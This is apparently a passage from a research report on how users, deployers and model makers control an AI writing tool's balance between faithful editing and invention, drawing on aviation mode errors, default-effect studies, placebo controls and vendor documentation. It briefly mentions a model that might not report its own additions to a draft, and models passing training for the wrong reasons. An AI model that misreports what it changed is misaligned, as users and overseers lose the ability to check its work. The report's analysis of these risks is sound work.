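Another remedy, which Sarter and Woods call "management by consent", is to let the system act on an instruction only after every member of the team, human and machine, has agreed to it. They point out that constant requests for agreement would defeat much of the purpose of automation. A system that interrupts only when the user is about to make a mistake would be less tiresome, but it would have to infer what she intends, and in an editing tool the model often lacks that information.

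Their simulator study also offers some evidence on whether users can choose a suitable level of automation for themselves. The pilots could do several tasks either by programming the flight computer or by using simpler modes that responded to direct commands.

| Task | Experienced pilots who chose the simpler mode | Pilots in training who chose the simpler mode |
|---|---|---|
| Following a radio bearing at low altitude | 93% | 17% |
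| Climbing to 5,000 feet | 79% | 100% |
| Making an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet | 21% | 83% |

The experienced pilots preferred simple modes at low altitude, where programming the computer would have taken their attention from flying, and used the computer when they had more time. Sarter and Woods say that the pilots in training tended always to use the highest level of automation, but on two of these three tasks most of them did the opposite. With only six pilots in that group, the safer conclusion is that they had not yet learned to match the mode to the situation. This supports giving trained users a choice of level. The study did not compare the pilots' choices with those of a system that changes its own level.

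Automated cars raise similar issues, because a driver has to know whether she or the car is responsible for steering and braking. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, a review by Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, found that existing displays were often simple and sometimes outdated, but that adding to them could easily overload the user. The reviewers consider predictive approaches a promising way to reduce the need for separate mode indicators.

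Researchers who study drivers often infer that a driver knows which mode is active when she behaves suitably for it. But she could do so out of habit, like the pilot who would have disconnected the automatic throttle without knowing why. A test of an editing tool would therefore need to ask users what they expect the tool to do, as well as record what they do.

### What counts as a mode in a language model

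An on-screen switch between "wording only" and "strengthen the argument" creates two modes in the ordinary sense, because the same typed request should have a different effect in each. Temperature is harder to classify because it can take any value in a range. A user may notice no difference between 0.4 and 0.5, so calling each value a mode would be of little use to her. It is more useful to count two states as separate modes when they differ in something she has to take into account, such as whether the model may add a case.

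By this test, a tool can have modes that appear nowhere on the screen. "Improve this paragraph" might produce a light edit under one set of deployer instructions and a new argument under another. The result could also change when the maker replaces the model, or when something earlier in the conversation changes how the model interprets the lawyer's request. A setting that someone has chosen may also have no effect, as when a model silently ignores a temperature value.

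Random sampling makes these hidden modes harder to recognise. Suppose an editing tool adds unwanted material to 2 per cent of paragraphs in a cautious mode and 10 per cent in a freer one. The chance of ten clean paragraphs in a row is 82 per cent (0.98¹⁰) in the cautious mode and 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰) in the freer one. The lawyer could easily see ten clean paragraphs and conclude that the tool never adds anything.

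Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, name three conditions that together make surprises most likely: the machine acts without an immediate instruction, the user only partly understands it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An editing tool can easily meet the second and third conditions. Lawyers have been misled about what such a tool would do, and an invented sentence can look exactly like an accurate one. The first condition fits an AI agent that carries out many steps in a row by itself much better than it fits a simple chatbot, which waits for a request.

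The finding about silent mode changes is probably the most important one to carry over. Suppose a deployer changes what a setting does once in every 100 requests and displays a notice each time. If the lawyer misses 35 per cent of the notices, about the rate in Boeing's research, and a missed change affects 20 requests before she discovers it, she will make mode errors on an average of 0.35 × 20 = 7 requests in every 100, which is about the limit in the decision model. Without notices, she would make errors on 20. The 35 per cent rate comes from pilots, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that rare changes can cause many errors if people are slow to discover them.

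The comparison with aviation is weaker on time pressure. The crew of Air Inter 148 had less than a minute between the start of the descent and the impact. A lawyer can usually leave a draft until the next day, and software can show her every difference from the original. If she looks at those differences, she has far better feedback than the pilots had. However, Woods and Sarter warn that complicated systems tend to demand the most attention when people are already busiest, which for a lawyer may be the hour before a filing deadline.

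An autopilot also has fewer states than a chatbot. Its modes have names and written rules, and airlines train pilots to use them. Even so, many of the pilots in the simulator did not know the rules. A chatbot user may have no training and no list of modes to learn. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing has proposed replacing the many modes of present autopilots with seven, each labelled with what the aircraft will do, such as "CLIMB". A deployer could likewise offer a few settings with names such as "may add cases". It would have to test whether the model's output matched them, because a clear label on an unreliable setting would give users false confidence.

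The change to the A320's display also supports showing the lawyer each edit in the draft itself, as well as a label for the active setting. She could then catch an invention even if she had forgotten the setting or the model had not followed it. The software should find the edits by comparing the draft with her original, because the model might not report its additions.

These findings favour letting the user control the switch and requiring the deployer to get her agreement before changing what it does. Researchers could test this arrangement by adapting the simulator study to give lawyers an editing tool, change its setting partway through with or without a notice, and ask them before each edit whether the tool might add new material. Comparing their answers with the tool's actual setting would give the rate of mode errors required for the decision model.

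## Experiments and surveys: how people use defaults and settings

Knowing which setting is on helps the lawyer only if she changes it when it doesn't suit her and the change works. Psychologists have measured how often people keep a default, mostly in choices such as pensions, organ donation and shopping. Other researchers have given people controls that did nothing, to see how they would react.

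### How much a default influences a choice

*The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an organ-donation experiment in which 79 per cent of people chose to donate when there was no default and they had to choose. The rate was 82 per cent when donating was the default and 42 per cent when not donating was the default. Compared with having no default, the first default raised the rate by 3 percentage points and the second lowered it by 37.

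A deployer could learn something similar by requiring a random sample of its users to choose between the two editing settings. Their choices would estimate *p*, the share who want invention, which the decision model requires. Settings that users leave unchanged are a poor guide to *p* because the default influences them.

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, combined 58 sets of results from 73,675 people. Each compared an opt-out design, where people get an option unless they refuse it, with an opt-in design, where they have to ask for it. The analysis measured the difference as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For yes-or-no choices, it used the formula

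$$d = 2\arcsin\sqrt{r_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{r_2}$$

Here *r₁* is the share of people who end up with the option under opt-out, and *r₂* is the share under opt-in. For the organ-donation figures of 82 and 42 per cent, *d* is 0.86. The average *d* over all 58 sets was 0.68. In the 38 sets with yes-or-no choices, the default changed the result by an average of 27 percentage points.

Making an option the default clearly led more people to choose it in 46 sets, had no clear effect in ten, and clearly led fewer people to choose it in two. Chance differences between samples explained only about 2 per cent of this variation, so the average effect is a poor forecast for any one product.

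Jachimowicz and colleagues considered three reasons why people keep a default. They may take it as a recommendation (endorsement), treat it as something they already have (endowment), or want to avoid the effort of changing it (ease). Two raters judged how strongly each experiment's design would trigger each reason. Defaults had larger effects in experiments rated higher on endorsement or endowment, but ease made no detectable difference. Effects were also larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. The experiments also differed in many other ways, and the raters agreed only moderately about endorsement and ease, so the analysis doesn't show that effort is unimportant.

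Users may take a default as the deployer's endorsement, which could be a particular problem in an editing tool. A lawyer who finds "strengthen the argument" already switched on may assume that the deployer considers it safe for briefs, so leaving it on is weak evidence that she wanted new material.

### Correcting for missing studies

Journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect, which can make an average too high. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for this bias by checking whether small studies were spread evenly around the average. They estimated that eight studies were missing, but that these had found large effects, so adding estimates for them raised *d* to 0.80. They suggest that researchers may not bother to report another success for a well-known effect. They also warn that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

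Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a large collection of experiments on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open. Their method combines several models of publication bias and gives more weight to those that better fit the data. They ran it once on all the results and once on only the most precise result from each study.

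| Type of nudge | *d* before correction | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Changing the structure of the choice, including defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Helping people to act on a decision | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that Szászi and colleagues, using another method, put the overall average at −0.01.

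Both corrections cover more than defaults. Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided for the group that includes defaults. If people would otherwise split about evenly on a yes-or-no choice, a *d* of 0.12 means a shift of about 6 percentage points, and a *d* of 0.23 means about 11. The plausible range is from no effect to about 24 points.

The research blog Data Colada criticised the original analysis for averaging 447 effects from very different kinds of nudge. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that this variation is important. Their paper had already noted that some nudges might work even if the average effect is near zero. The deployer of an editing tool should therefore measure the effect of its own default, for example by giving random groups of users different defaults and counting how many in each group end up with each setting.

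### How many people use a control

Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, had 762 US adults browse a Twitter feed for 60 seconds. Some had a slider that selected posts by popularity, some had a fake slider that showed a random selection, some had a button that only swapped the first two threads, and the rest had no control. Only 32 per cent of those with the working slider used it, compared with 28 per cent for the fake slider and 29 per cent for the button.

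These people were browsing feeds built from topics they had picked. In follow-up tests, 123 people browsed their own Twitter feeds and used the slider in 60 to 67 per cent of sessions. They may have cared more about the result, but Hsu and colleagues had also recruited most of them differently, so the comparison doesn't show whether that was the reason.

The decision model shows what a 30 per cent rate would mean for an editing tool. In its main example, 90 per cent of users want invention, and the losses are 100 for an unwanted invention, 1 for unwanted caution and 0.1 for using the switch. If 30 per cent of the users whose default is wrong for them change it, the average loss per request falls from 10 to 7 with the inventive default and from 0.9 to 0.66 with the faithful default. About 91 per cent of the users who want faithfulness would have to switch invention off for the inventive default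 to do as well as a faithful default that nobody changed.

The two groups are also unlikely to use the switch equally often. A user who wanted a stronger argument can see that she didn't get one, so she has a reason to look for the setting, but a user who wanted only an edit may not notice an invented sentence. This is a further reason to make the faithful setting the default in a legal tool, even if users can change it.

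A control that few people use may still be valuable to those who do. A company should consider this before removing one, as when Microsoft removed the three styles from its Bing chatbot.

### A little control goes a long way

People often refuse to rely on a statistical model once they know that it makes mistakes, even if its mistakes are smaller than their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether letting people adjust the model would change this. Participants estimated how high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student, and earned more money for better estimates. They could rely on their own judgement or use a model, and were told that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

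The first experiment had 288 participants in a laboratory and the second had 816 online. The table shows how many participants chose the model under each rule.

| What participants could do to the model's estimates | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule any 10 of the 20 | 73% | Not tested |
| Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
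| Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

People were much more willing to accept the model when they could make a small adjustment, but the size of the adjustment hardly mattered. An adjustment of 2 percentiles is trivial compared with an average error of 17.5 percentiles.

In a third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people online to accept the model's estimates unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. After ten estimates, the two groups that could make adjustments were about equally satisfied with the process, and both were more satisfied than the group that could not. But the people who could adjust freely made larger errors than those who had to accept the model's estimates.

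Having some control also seemed to increase trust in the model. When participants chose a method for a second round, 30 per cent of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, against 12 per cent of those who had not. Part of this difference may have arisen because the group without control had made no estimates of their own and so had no feedback on how well they would do. Still, the result suggests that users who feel in control of a legal tool might check its output less carefully. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that clarifying questions led people to spend less time reviewing an assistant's recommendations.

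These experiments don't support limiting users' control over an editing tool in the same way. The limits improved the estimates because the model was better at the task than most participants. The lawyer knows better than the model whether she wanted a new argument, so a limit on her choice could make the result worse. As in the experiments, though, a deployer could satisfy users with a control that changes very little.

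### Controls that do nothing

In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people controls that did not work. In an interview study and an online experiment, people browsed a social media feed with or without a control that was supposed to change which posts they saw. People with a control were more satisfied whether or not it worked. A fake slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale.

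Users often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match what they had asked for. A lawyer who receives an invented case might likewise blame the wording of her request, when the "precise" setting had no effect. She would then be less likely to complain, and the deployer less likely to discover the fault.

Hsu and colleagues, who included Vaccaro, designed their experiment to find out why the fake slider had worked, but they found a much smaller effect. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two of their five groups was about 0.13 of a point on a seven-point scale. This may be because the 2018 feed showed ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider brought up posts that people could not otherwise see. In the later experiment, people could see more posts by scrolling.

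People who used the fake slider seemed to feel slightly more in control, and feeling more in control went with slightly higher satisfaction. The fake slider multiplied the odds of a high score for feeling in control by about 1.5, and the working slider by about 1.3. Both figures are too uncertain to show that one slider did better than the other, and both effects could be due to chance. People who saw a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied than people without one.

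Having a choice does not always create a false sense of control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people on choices such as picking between lottery tickets with the same chance of winning. These choices rarely made people feel more likely to get the result they wanted.

However, the label "AI" may raise expectations by itself. Hsu and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people believed an AI was adapting a puzzle or game to them. The participants thought they performed better, or felt more absorbed in the game, although no AI was involved.

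A deployer could also create a fake control by accident, for example with a "precise" to "creative" slider that only changes the temperature setting, which the model ignores. The answers will still vary a little between requests, and a user who has just moved the slider could easily mistake that variation for the slider's effect.

### Why satisfaction is poor evidence that a control works

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were about as satisfied with limited control as with unlimited control. Vaccaro and colleagues found that satisfaction rose even when the control did nothing. People can therefore report high satisfaction whether a control works well, barely works or is broken. The smaller effect in 2025 weakens the claim that fake controls please people, but it doesn't make satisfaction a better test of whether a control works, because the working slider hardly raised satisfaction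 either.

Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, makes the point exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{works}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{fails}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{works})}{P(\text{fails})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{works})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{fails})}$$

Suppose a deployer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its "wording only" setting works. If 70 per cent of users would be satisfied with a working setting and 65 per cent with a broken one, then hearing that a user is satisfied raises the deployer's estimate only to about 52 per cent.

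Suppose the setting adds material to 1 per cent of paragraphs if it works and 10 per cent if it is broken. If the deployer compares 50 test outputs with the original paragraphs and finds no additions, the chance that the setting works rises to about 99 per cent. These figures are invented, but a count of additions will usually provide much better evidence than a satisfaction survey, because it measures what the setting is supposed to control.

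Satisfaction still matters for other purposes, because a tool that people dislike will lose users, however faithful it is. Dietvorst and colleagues also show that giving people some control can persuade them to accept a useful but imperfect system. But a deployer that relies on satisfaction alone has little reason to repair a broken setting. Hsu and colleagues argue that fake controls on social media are rarely ethical, and cite a misleading Facebook setting that offered to restrict data sharing to "Friends Only". Facebook still shared the data with apps that those friends used, which led to a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement.

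### Who people think should deal with the harms

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) asked 960 people in the United States who should be responsible for AI's failures. They ran the survey in August 2025, with a small replacement sample that September. Each person read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot. In one, the chatbot drafted a letter contesting a parking ticket and cited precedents that did not exist. In another, a lawyer copied its output into court filings without checking it.

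At the end, participants wrote in their own words who should address the potential harms of generative AI. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, and one answer could fall into several.

| Who should address the harms | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | 48.9% |
| AI companies | 46.7% |
| Several parties together | 29.5% |
| End users | 11.6% |
| The general public | 7.1% |

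The gap between government and AI companies is too small to rank one above the other. People answered in their own words, so the low figure for users does not necessarily mean that those who named only the government rejected a role for users. Those who did name users often wanted them to check the output and avoid relying on it too much.

The sample was not typical of US adults. In it, 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent in a Pew Research Center survey that Li and colleagues cite. They also mention an earlier US survey in which people gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility than companies. The results may therefore depend on who answers and how researchers ask the question.

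Participants knew more about errors they could see than about decisions made before a product reached them. When asked what could go wrong in a scenario, about 27 per cent of those who answered mentioned hallucination, but few mentioned a lack of openness about a model's abilities and limits. If people don't know that a maker can lock the temperature or that a deployer writes hidden instructions, their answers cannot reflect who controls the result.

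The question about harms is also separate from who should set the balance between faithfulness and invention, because people can consistently leave that choice to users and ask companies to make the available choices safe. A novelist, for example, could want to choose how freely a model invents and still expect its maker to prevent dangerous medical advice.

An opinion survey can show whether people would consider an arrangement fair, whom they would blame when it failed, and what they need to be told, but not which party has the best information or whether a setting works. A majority also cannot settle how much weight to give the client or the opposing side in a legal case, who may bear most of the loss from an invented precedent without ever using the tool. Researchers would learn more by asking who should decide whether a writing assistant may add facts, with separate questions for a novel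 and a legal brief. They could also tell half the participants who controls each setting, to see whether that changed their answers.

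## The product record: settings that companies offered, withdrew or reserved

Software companies have taken several positions on who should set the balance, and some have changed their minds. Their announcements and documentation are good evidence of which controls they offered and what reasons they gave, but not of whether users were better off. Judging that would require comparing people's work before and after a change.

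### Microsoft's three styles

In March 2023, Microsoft gave the chatbot in its Bing search engine a switch with three positions. "Precise" produced shorter answers that kept closer to search results, "Creative" produced longer and more descriptive ones, and "Balanced" fell in between. Part of the screen changed colour to show which style was active. Microsoft said it wanted users to decide which behaviour suited them.

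Microsoft's description was about length and searching. The company didn't promise that Precise would make fewer errors, although the name suggests it. The colours helped users see which style was on, but not predict whether it would add something they hadn't asked for.

Besides the switch, the system's own guesses about what users wanted affected how much it invented. According to Microsoft's *The basics of Copilot in Bing* (2024), the chatbot, by then renamed Copilot, based its answers on web pages when users were looking for information, and usually wrote something creative when it detected a creative request, such as one beginning "write me a". A request like "Improve this paragraph of my brief" fits neither description. If a request was ambiguous, the system could have the model add details to it, and users could find the revised request in their chat history.

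In July 2024, users noticed that the styles had gone. _DebNotFound_ (2024) complained in *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*, a thread on Microsoft's community forum, that there had been no official notice. The only explanation in the thread is second-hand, from a customer called martings who quoted a reply from Microsoft support. Microsoft support said the company had removed the selector "to limit the cognitive overhead of model selection on the end-user", wanted Copilot to choose the right model for the conversation, and was updating its documentation.

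The decision model can test that reason. Its main example put the effort of using a switch at 0.1 per request and the expected loss from wrong guesses at 10.9 times their rate. Automatic selection then beats the switch only if

$$10.9e < 0.1 + 10.9m$$

where *e* is the rate at which the system guesses wrongly and *m* is the rate at which users make mode errors. Dividing by 10.9 gives *e* < *m* + 0.009. Saving users the effort therefore makes up for less than one extra wrong guess in a hundred requests. The inputs are made up, and for casual questions a wrong guess costs far less, so Microsoft may have been right about most of its users. But the argument from effort is weak for anyone who does work where an invention is expensive.

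A few users complained on a support forum after automatic selection replaced Copilot's style selector. _DebNotFound_ had used the Precise setting for mathematics, physics and programming, and expected wrong answers without it. Another customer, pianoplayer61, reported that Copilot was choosing wrongly and giving only creative answers, but without the selector could judge the style only from the answers. These posts don't show how common the problem was, since users who were content with automatic selection had no reason to post.

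_DebNotFound_ wondered whether Microsoft was trying to sell its paid version. The reports in the thread are inconclusive. Another customer still had the Precise option at work but not on the free version at home, while pianoplayer61 had lost the choice despite paying.

martings also offered a workaround, which was to include the word "creative", "balanced" or "precise" in the request, and said this was equivalent to the old selector. That may be too hopeful. If the buttons chose between models, as the support reply implies, a typed word would have the same effect only if the system treated it as a command to switch. Otherwise the model would simply interpret "precise" along with the rest of the request.

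### The withdrawal of temperature

Ordinary users seldom see the temperature setting, but deployers could once rely on having it. The leading model makers have since removed it from many of their models. OpenAI had begun doing so by the time it released GPT-5 in 2025. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because the model supports only the default of 1. One commenter replies that developers needn't worry about temperature because GPT-5 is a reasoning model. Another objects that this is no reason to remove the setting.

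OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* allows developers to set temperature only when reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so deployers cannot adjust their temperature. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but deployers must give up reasoning to adjust temperature.

Anthropic withdrew the temperature setting one model at a time. *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the launches of four models that reject requests with a non-default temperature: Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 in May, Sonnet 5 in June and Haiku 5.5 in October. In August, Anthropic also dropped the setting from its Python software library. Older models such as Sonnet 4.6 still accept other values, but deployers cannot rely on them for ever. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 in August and scheduled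 Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November.

Google advised developers to leave Gemini 3 at its default temperature of 1.0. It had marked the developer guide for that model for removal by June 2026, when Tech Dev Notes (2026) copied the page. Google now calls the temperature setting deprecated and tells developers to delete it from requests to its newer Flash and Flash-Lite models. Those models currently ignore any value they receive. According to a blog post by the developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google says future generations will return an error instead.

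The same request can therefore have four different results, depending on where a deployer sends it.

| Model and service | What happens to a temperature of 0.2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI does not support it |
| GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI allows it only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google ignores it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, from Anthropic | Anthropic returns an error |
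| Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, through OpenRouter | OpenRouter ignores it |

The last row covers OpenRouter, an intermediary that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter (2026) says it will "silently" ignore a temperature value sent to Opus 4.7, so the request still succeeds, and it does the same for Sonnet 5. Developers whose product sends a temperature value directly to Claude would learn at once that they had lost the setting, because the product would stop working until they removed it. If the product used OpenRouter instead, it would keep running and they might never find out.

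A deployer could end up with a fake control in this way, for example by replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter in a tool whose slider sets the temperature. Nothing would draw attention to the difference, as with the silent mode changes that pilots missed. Schmalbach points out that a test that only checks whether a request succeeded will miss it too.

The deployer could detect that a model was ignoring the temperature setting by sending it one short request many times. In the three-word example from the explanation of temperature, a model running at 0.5 would choose "granted" about 87 times in 100. A model that ignored the setting and ran at 1 would choose it about 67 times, and rarely more than 76.

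Losing the temperature setting does little harm to accuracy, because experiments found that temperature has only a weak effect on factual error. It does more harm to deployers who want varied output or who had tuned a product around one value. In *[Gemini 3.5 Flash] Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer argued that longer conversations need lower temperatures and that the new model was therefore unsuitable for them. Roig's results give some reason to doubt this, since some models working with long documents were more likely to get stuck in a loop at temperature 0.

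### The missing reasons

None of this explains why the makers removed a setting that developers were using. Anthropic's *Migration guide* recommends written instructions for guiding the newer models, and tells developers who used temperature 0 to get repeatable results that this setting never guaranteed identical outputs. The warning is fair, but a setting can be useful even if its outputs are not perfectly repeatable.

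One possible reason is legal. Since 2 August 2026, European Union law has required companies to mark text generated by AI. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Anthropic's method. When several next words would serve equally well, the watermark replaces the random number normally used to choose between them with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a long passage follows the resulting pattern.

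The watermarking method depends on random choices, and at temperature 0 there are none. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that text from several older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer has changed the temperature. Preventing developers from changing the temperature would remove that problem.

Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for locking the temperature of Opus 4.7, and the dates fit only loosely. It locked the setting in April and announced the watermark in August, although it could have seen the law coming. OpenAI had restricted temperature on GPT-5 the year before. If the explanation is even partly right, a regulator unintentionally narrowed deployers' control over a model.

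### Effort and instructions instead

All three makers now direct developers towards reasoning effort and written instructions. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* suggests using the thinking level, its name for effort, or a schema, a fixed format for the output. A schema could require an editing tool to list every added sentence with its source. This would make additions easier to find, but the tool could still invent a source.

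The effort setting can affect how far a model goes beyond a request. Anthropic says that at low and medium effort, Opus 4.7 limits its work to what the user asked for. A deployer might therefore choose low effort for a copy-edit. But the setting exists to trade quality against speed and cost, and its effect on additions varies between models. On Opus 5, lower effort reduces the model's reasoning but doesn't reliably shorten its answer, and Anthropic advises developers to rerun their own tests instead of reusing an old value.

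Companies also change how their models interpret requests that leave something open. Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as more literal than its predecessor and says it "does not infer requests you didn't make", which would suit a lawyer who wanted only better wording. Opus 5 followed three months later, and Anthropic tells developers that the documents Opus 5 writes are longer by default and that they should set explicit limits on narrow tasks. A deployer who moved an editing tool from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 without changing its instructions or settings could find it adding more.

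OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask the user a question when the answer could change the result, and that this can make it stop where a user expected it to continue. For developers who dislike the interruptions, OpenAI supplies instructions to paste in. One is to infer what the user intends and "bias towards action". Another is to finish any reversible work first, so that the user has something concrete to approve.

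The second instruction would suit the lawyer quite well. The model could make a light edit, show it to her, and ask whether she wanted a stronger argument. The first would bring back the guessing that the maker had trained the model to avoid, and she could not tell that it had. The same sample text includes an instruction not to add unsolicited warnings about hypothetical risks. In a legal tool, that might suppress a useful reminder to check a new citation.

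The companies that sell the models wrote these descriptions, which don't report how often the models add unwanted material or ask unnecessary questions. They do show that the maker sets how much a model infers about the user's intent by default, changes that default from one model to the next, and lets the deployer change it again. Users have no say unless they write their own instructions.

### OpenAI's levels of authority

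Once the balance depends on written instructions, somebody has to decide whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks every instruction by level of authority. It calls the deployer the "developer".

| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nothing |
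| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages to the model | Root rules, or OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | The deployer, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Higher levels; the deployer can also replace the defaults |
| User | The user, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Higher levels; the user or deployer can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Model Spec | Any instruction, or simply the context |

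The model is supposed to collect every instruction that might apply, then discard any that conflicts with one from a higher level, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that looks like a mistake. Quoted text and retrieved web pages have no authority of their own. If the lawyer had left a note in her draft saying "add a case here", the model should treat the note as part of the text, unless she had asked it to act on her notes.

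The two lowest levels matter most for faithfulness and invention. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style are guidelines, which the model may adjust to suit the context. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed some swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, which only an explicit instruction can override, because OpenAI does not want them to "quietly drift based on vibes".

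This is a sensible place to draw the line. A novelist who asks for a villain's childhood is plainly asking for something untrue. When a lawyer types "improve", the model may guess that she wants a more formal tone, but not that she would accept a made-up precedent. In the decision model's terms, OpenAI allows inference where a wrong guess would do little harm and requires an instruction where it would do serious harm.

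But the truthfulness rule covers factuality much better than faithfulness, so it protects her only against false additions. Adding a real precedent she didn't want would pass any test of truth, and so would silently correcting the date in her draft. Whether the model makes such changes depends on how it interprets "improve".

The order of the levels also gives the deployer power over the user. If a deployer writes "never add a case" and the lawyer asks for one, the model should refuse her. If the deployer writes "strengthen every argument" and she types "change only the wording", the deployer's instruction comes first. A deployer can also explicitly override the default of truthfulness. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know what a deployer has told the model, and says it trusts the market to punish deployers who restrict users too much. Market pressure works best against restrictions,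 because users notice them. Users are less likely to notice a hidden instruction that makes the model invent, and so less likely to leave because of it.

OpenAI promises more in its own products. It says that in ChatGPT, personalisation will never override anything above the guideline level, and the company will never use its system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity. It encourages other deployers to follow the first promise but doesn't require them to.

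OpenAI also argues against leaving everything to inference. A model has only the current conversation to go on and, OpenAI says, "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". Written defaults make behaviour easier to predict when that information is missing. In 2024, Microsoft support argued almost the reverse, that the system should choose so that the user doesn't have to. The two positions are compatible if the system infers only matters like tone, but Microsoft's styles affected how closely an answer kept to search results.

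### Whether models follow the rules

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, usually now or within the next three months. The company says its models do not yet follow all of it. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it, and it cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

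OpenAI released test scenarios for measuring compliance along with its March 2026 account. The scenarios cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. OpenAI reports that newer models comply better across the board, but notes that part of the improvement, a small part in its view, comes from judging older models by rules written after they were trained.

A broad test like this can show that a company's models are getting closer to following its rules. But it provides little evidence about any one rule, because a few examples cannot establish a low failure rate. The most demanding case in the decision model required thousands of error-free tests. The company being judged also wrote the rules and chose the scenarios, although it has published both so that others can check them.

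### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets up similar layers of control. Anthropic fixes the outer limits, deployers can adjust the model's defaults within them, and users can adjust the defaults further within whatever limits the deployer sets.

The constitution's honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, meaning statements that the model puts forward as true. Brainstorming, persuasive writing and role-play that the user has set up do not count as lying. A novelist therefore needs no special permission to have the model invent a villain's childhood, because both treat it as fiction.

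The lawyer's brief is a harder case because it is persuasive writing that makes factual claims. The exemption lets the model argue her side without believing it, but it can hardly excuse a made-up precedent, since she would take the citation as a sincere claim that the case exists. A single paragraph can contain both advocacy and sincere claims, so the model has to tell them apart sentence by sentence. OpenAI's approach depends on whether somebody gave permission to depart from the truth, while Anthropic's depends on whether anyone will take the words as true. Anthropic's is more useful for a request like "strengthen the argument", because permission to argue freely might look like permission to invent.

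### Control over the sources

Some companies let users or institutions choose what a model works from rather than how creative it should be. Protégé, an assistant from the legal research company LexisNexis, lets lawyers switch between a version grounded in legal sources and general-purpose models. A law firm can turn the general-purpose models off. LexisNexis later added automatic model selection.

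This switch is clearer than "precise" or "creative" because a lawyer can understand the difference between an answer drawn from legal sources and one drawn from a model's general knowledge. But it doesn't fully settle the balance between faithfulness and invention, since she might want a bold new argument from the grounded assistant, or only a grammar check from a general model. Automatic selection also brings back the problem Microsoft's customers complained about, unless the tool shows which kind of model it has chosen and lets her change it.

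The firm can turn off the general models, which adds a decision-maker between the software company and the lawyer. In the worked example, a lawyer who bore only 5 of the 100 units of loss from an unwanted invention preferred the inventive default. If her firm bore another 10, she and the firm together would lose an average of 1.5 units per request under that default and 0.9 under the faithful one. The firm therefore has a good reason to restrict a choice that she might make carelessly. But turning the models off would also restrict colleagues who use them for harmless work, such as drafting an invitation.

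Cloud services have begun to offer institutions a similar power over web sources. Since October 2026, administrators at organisations that use Anthropic's models have been able to stop the models from retrieving web pages, or to list the sites the models may or may not visit. If an administrator turns retrieval off, a request that includes it fails with an error, so it is clear that no pages were retrieved.

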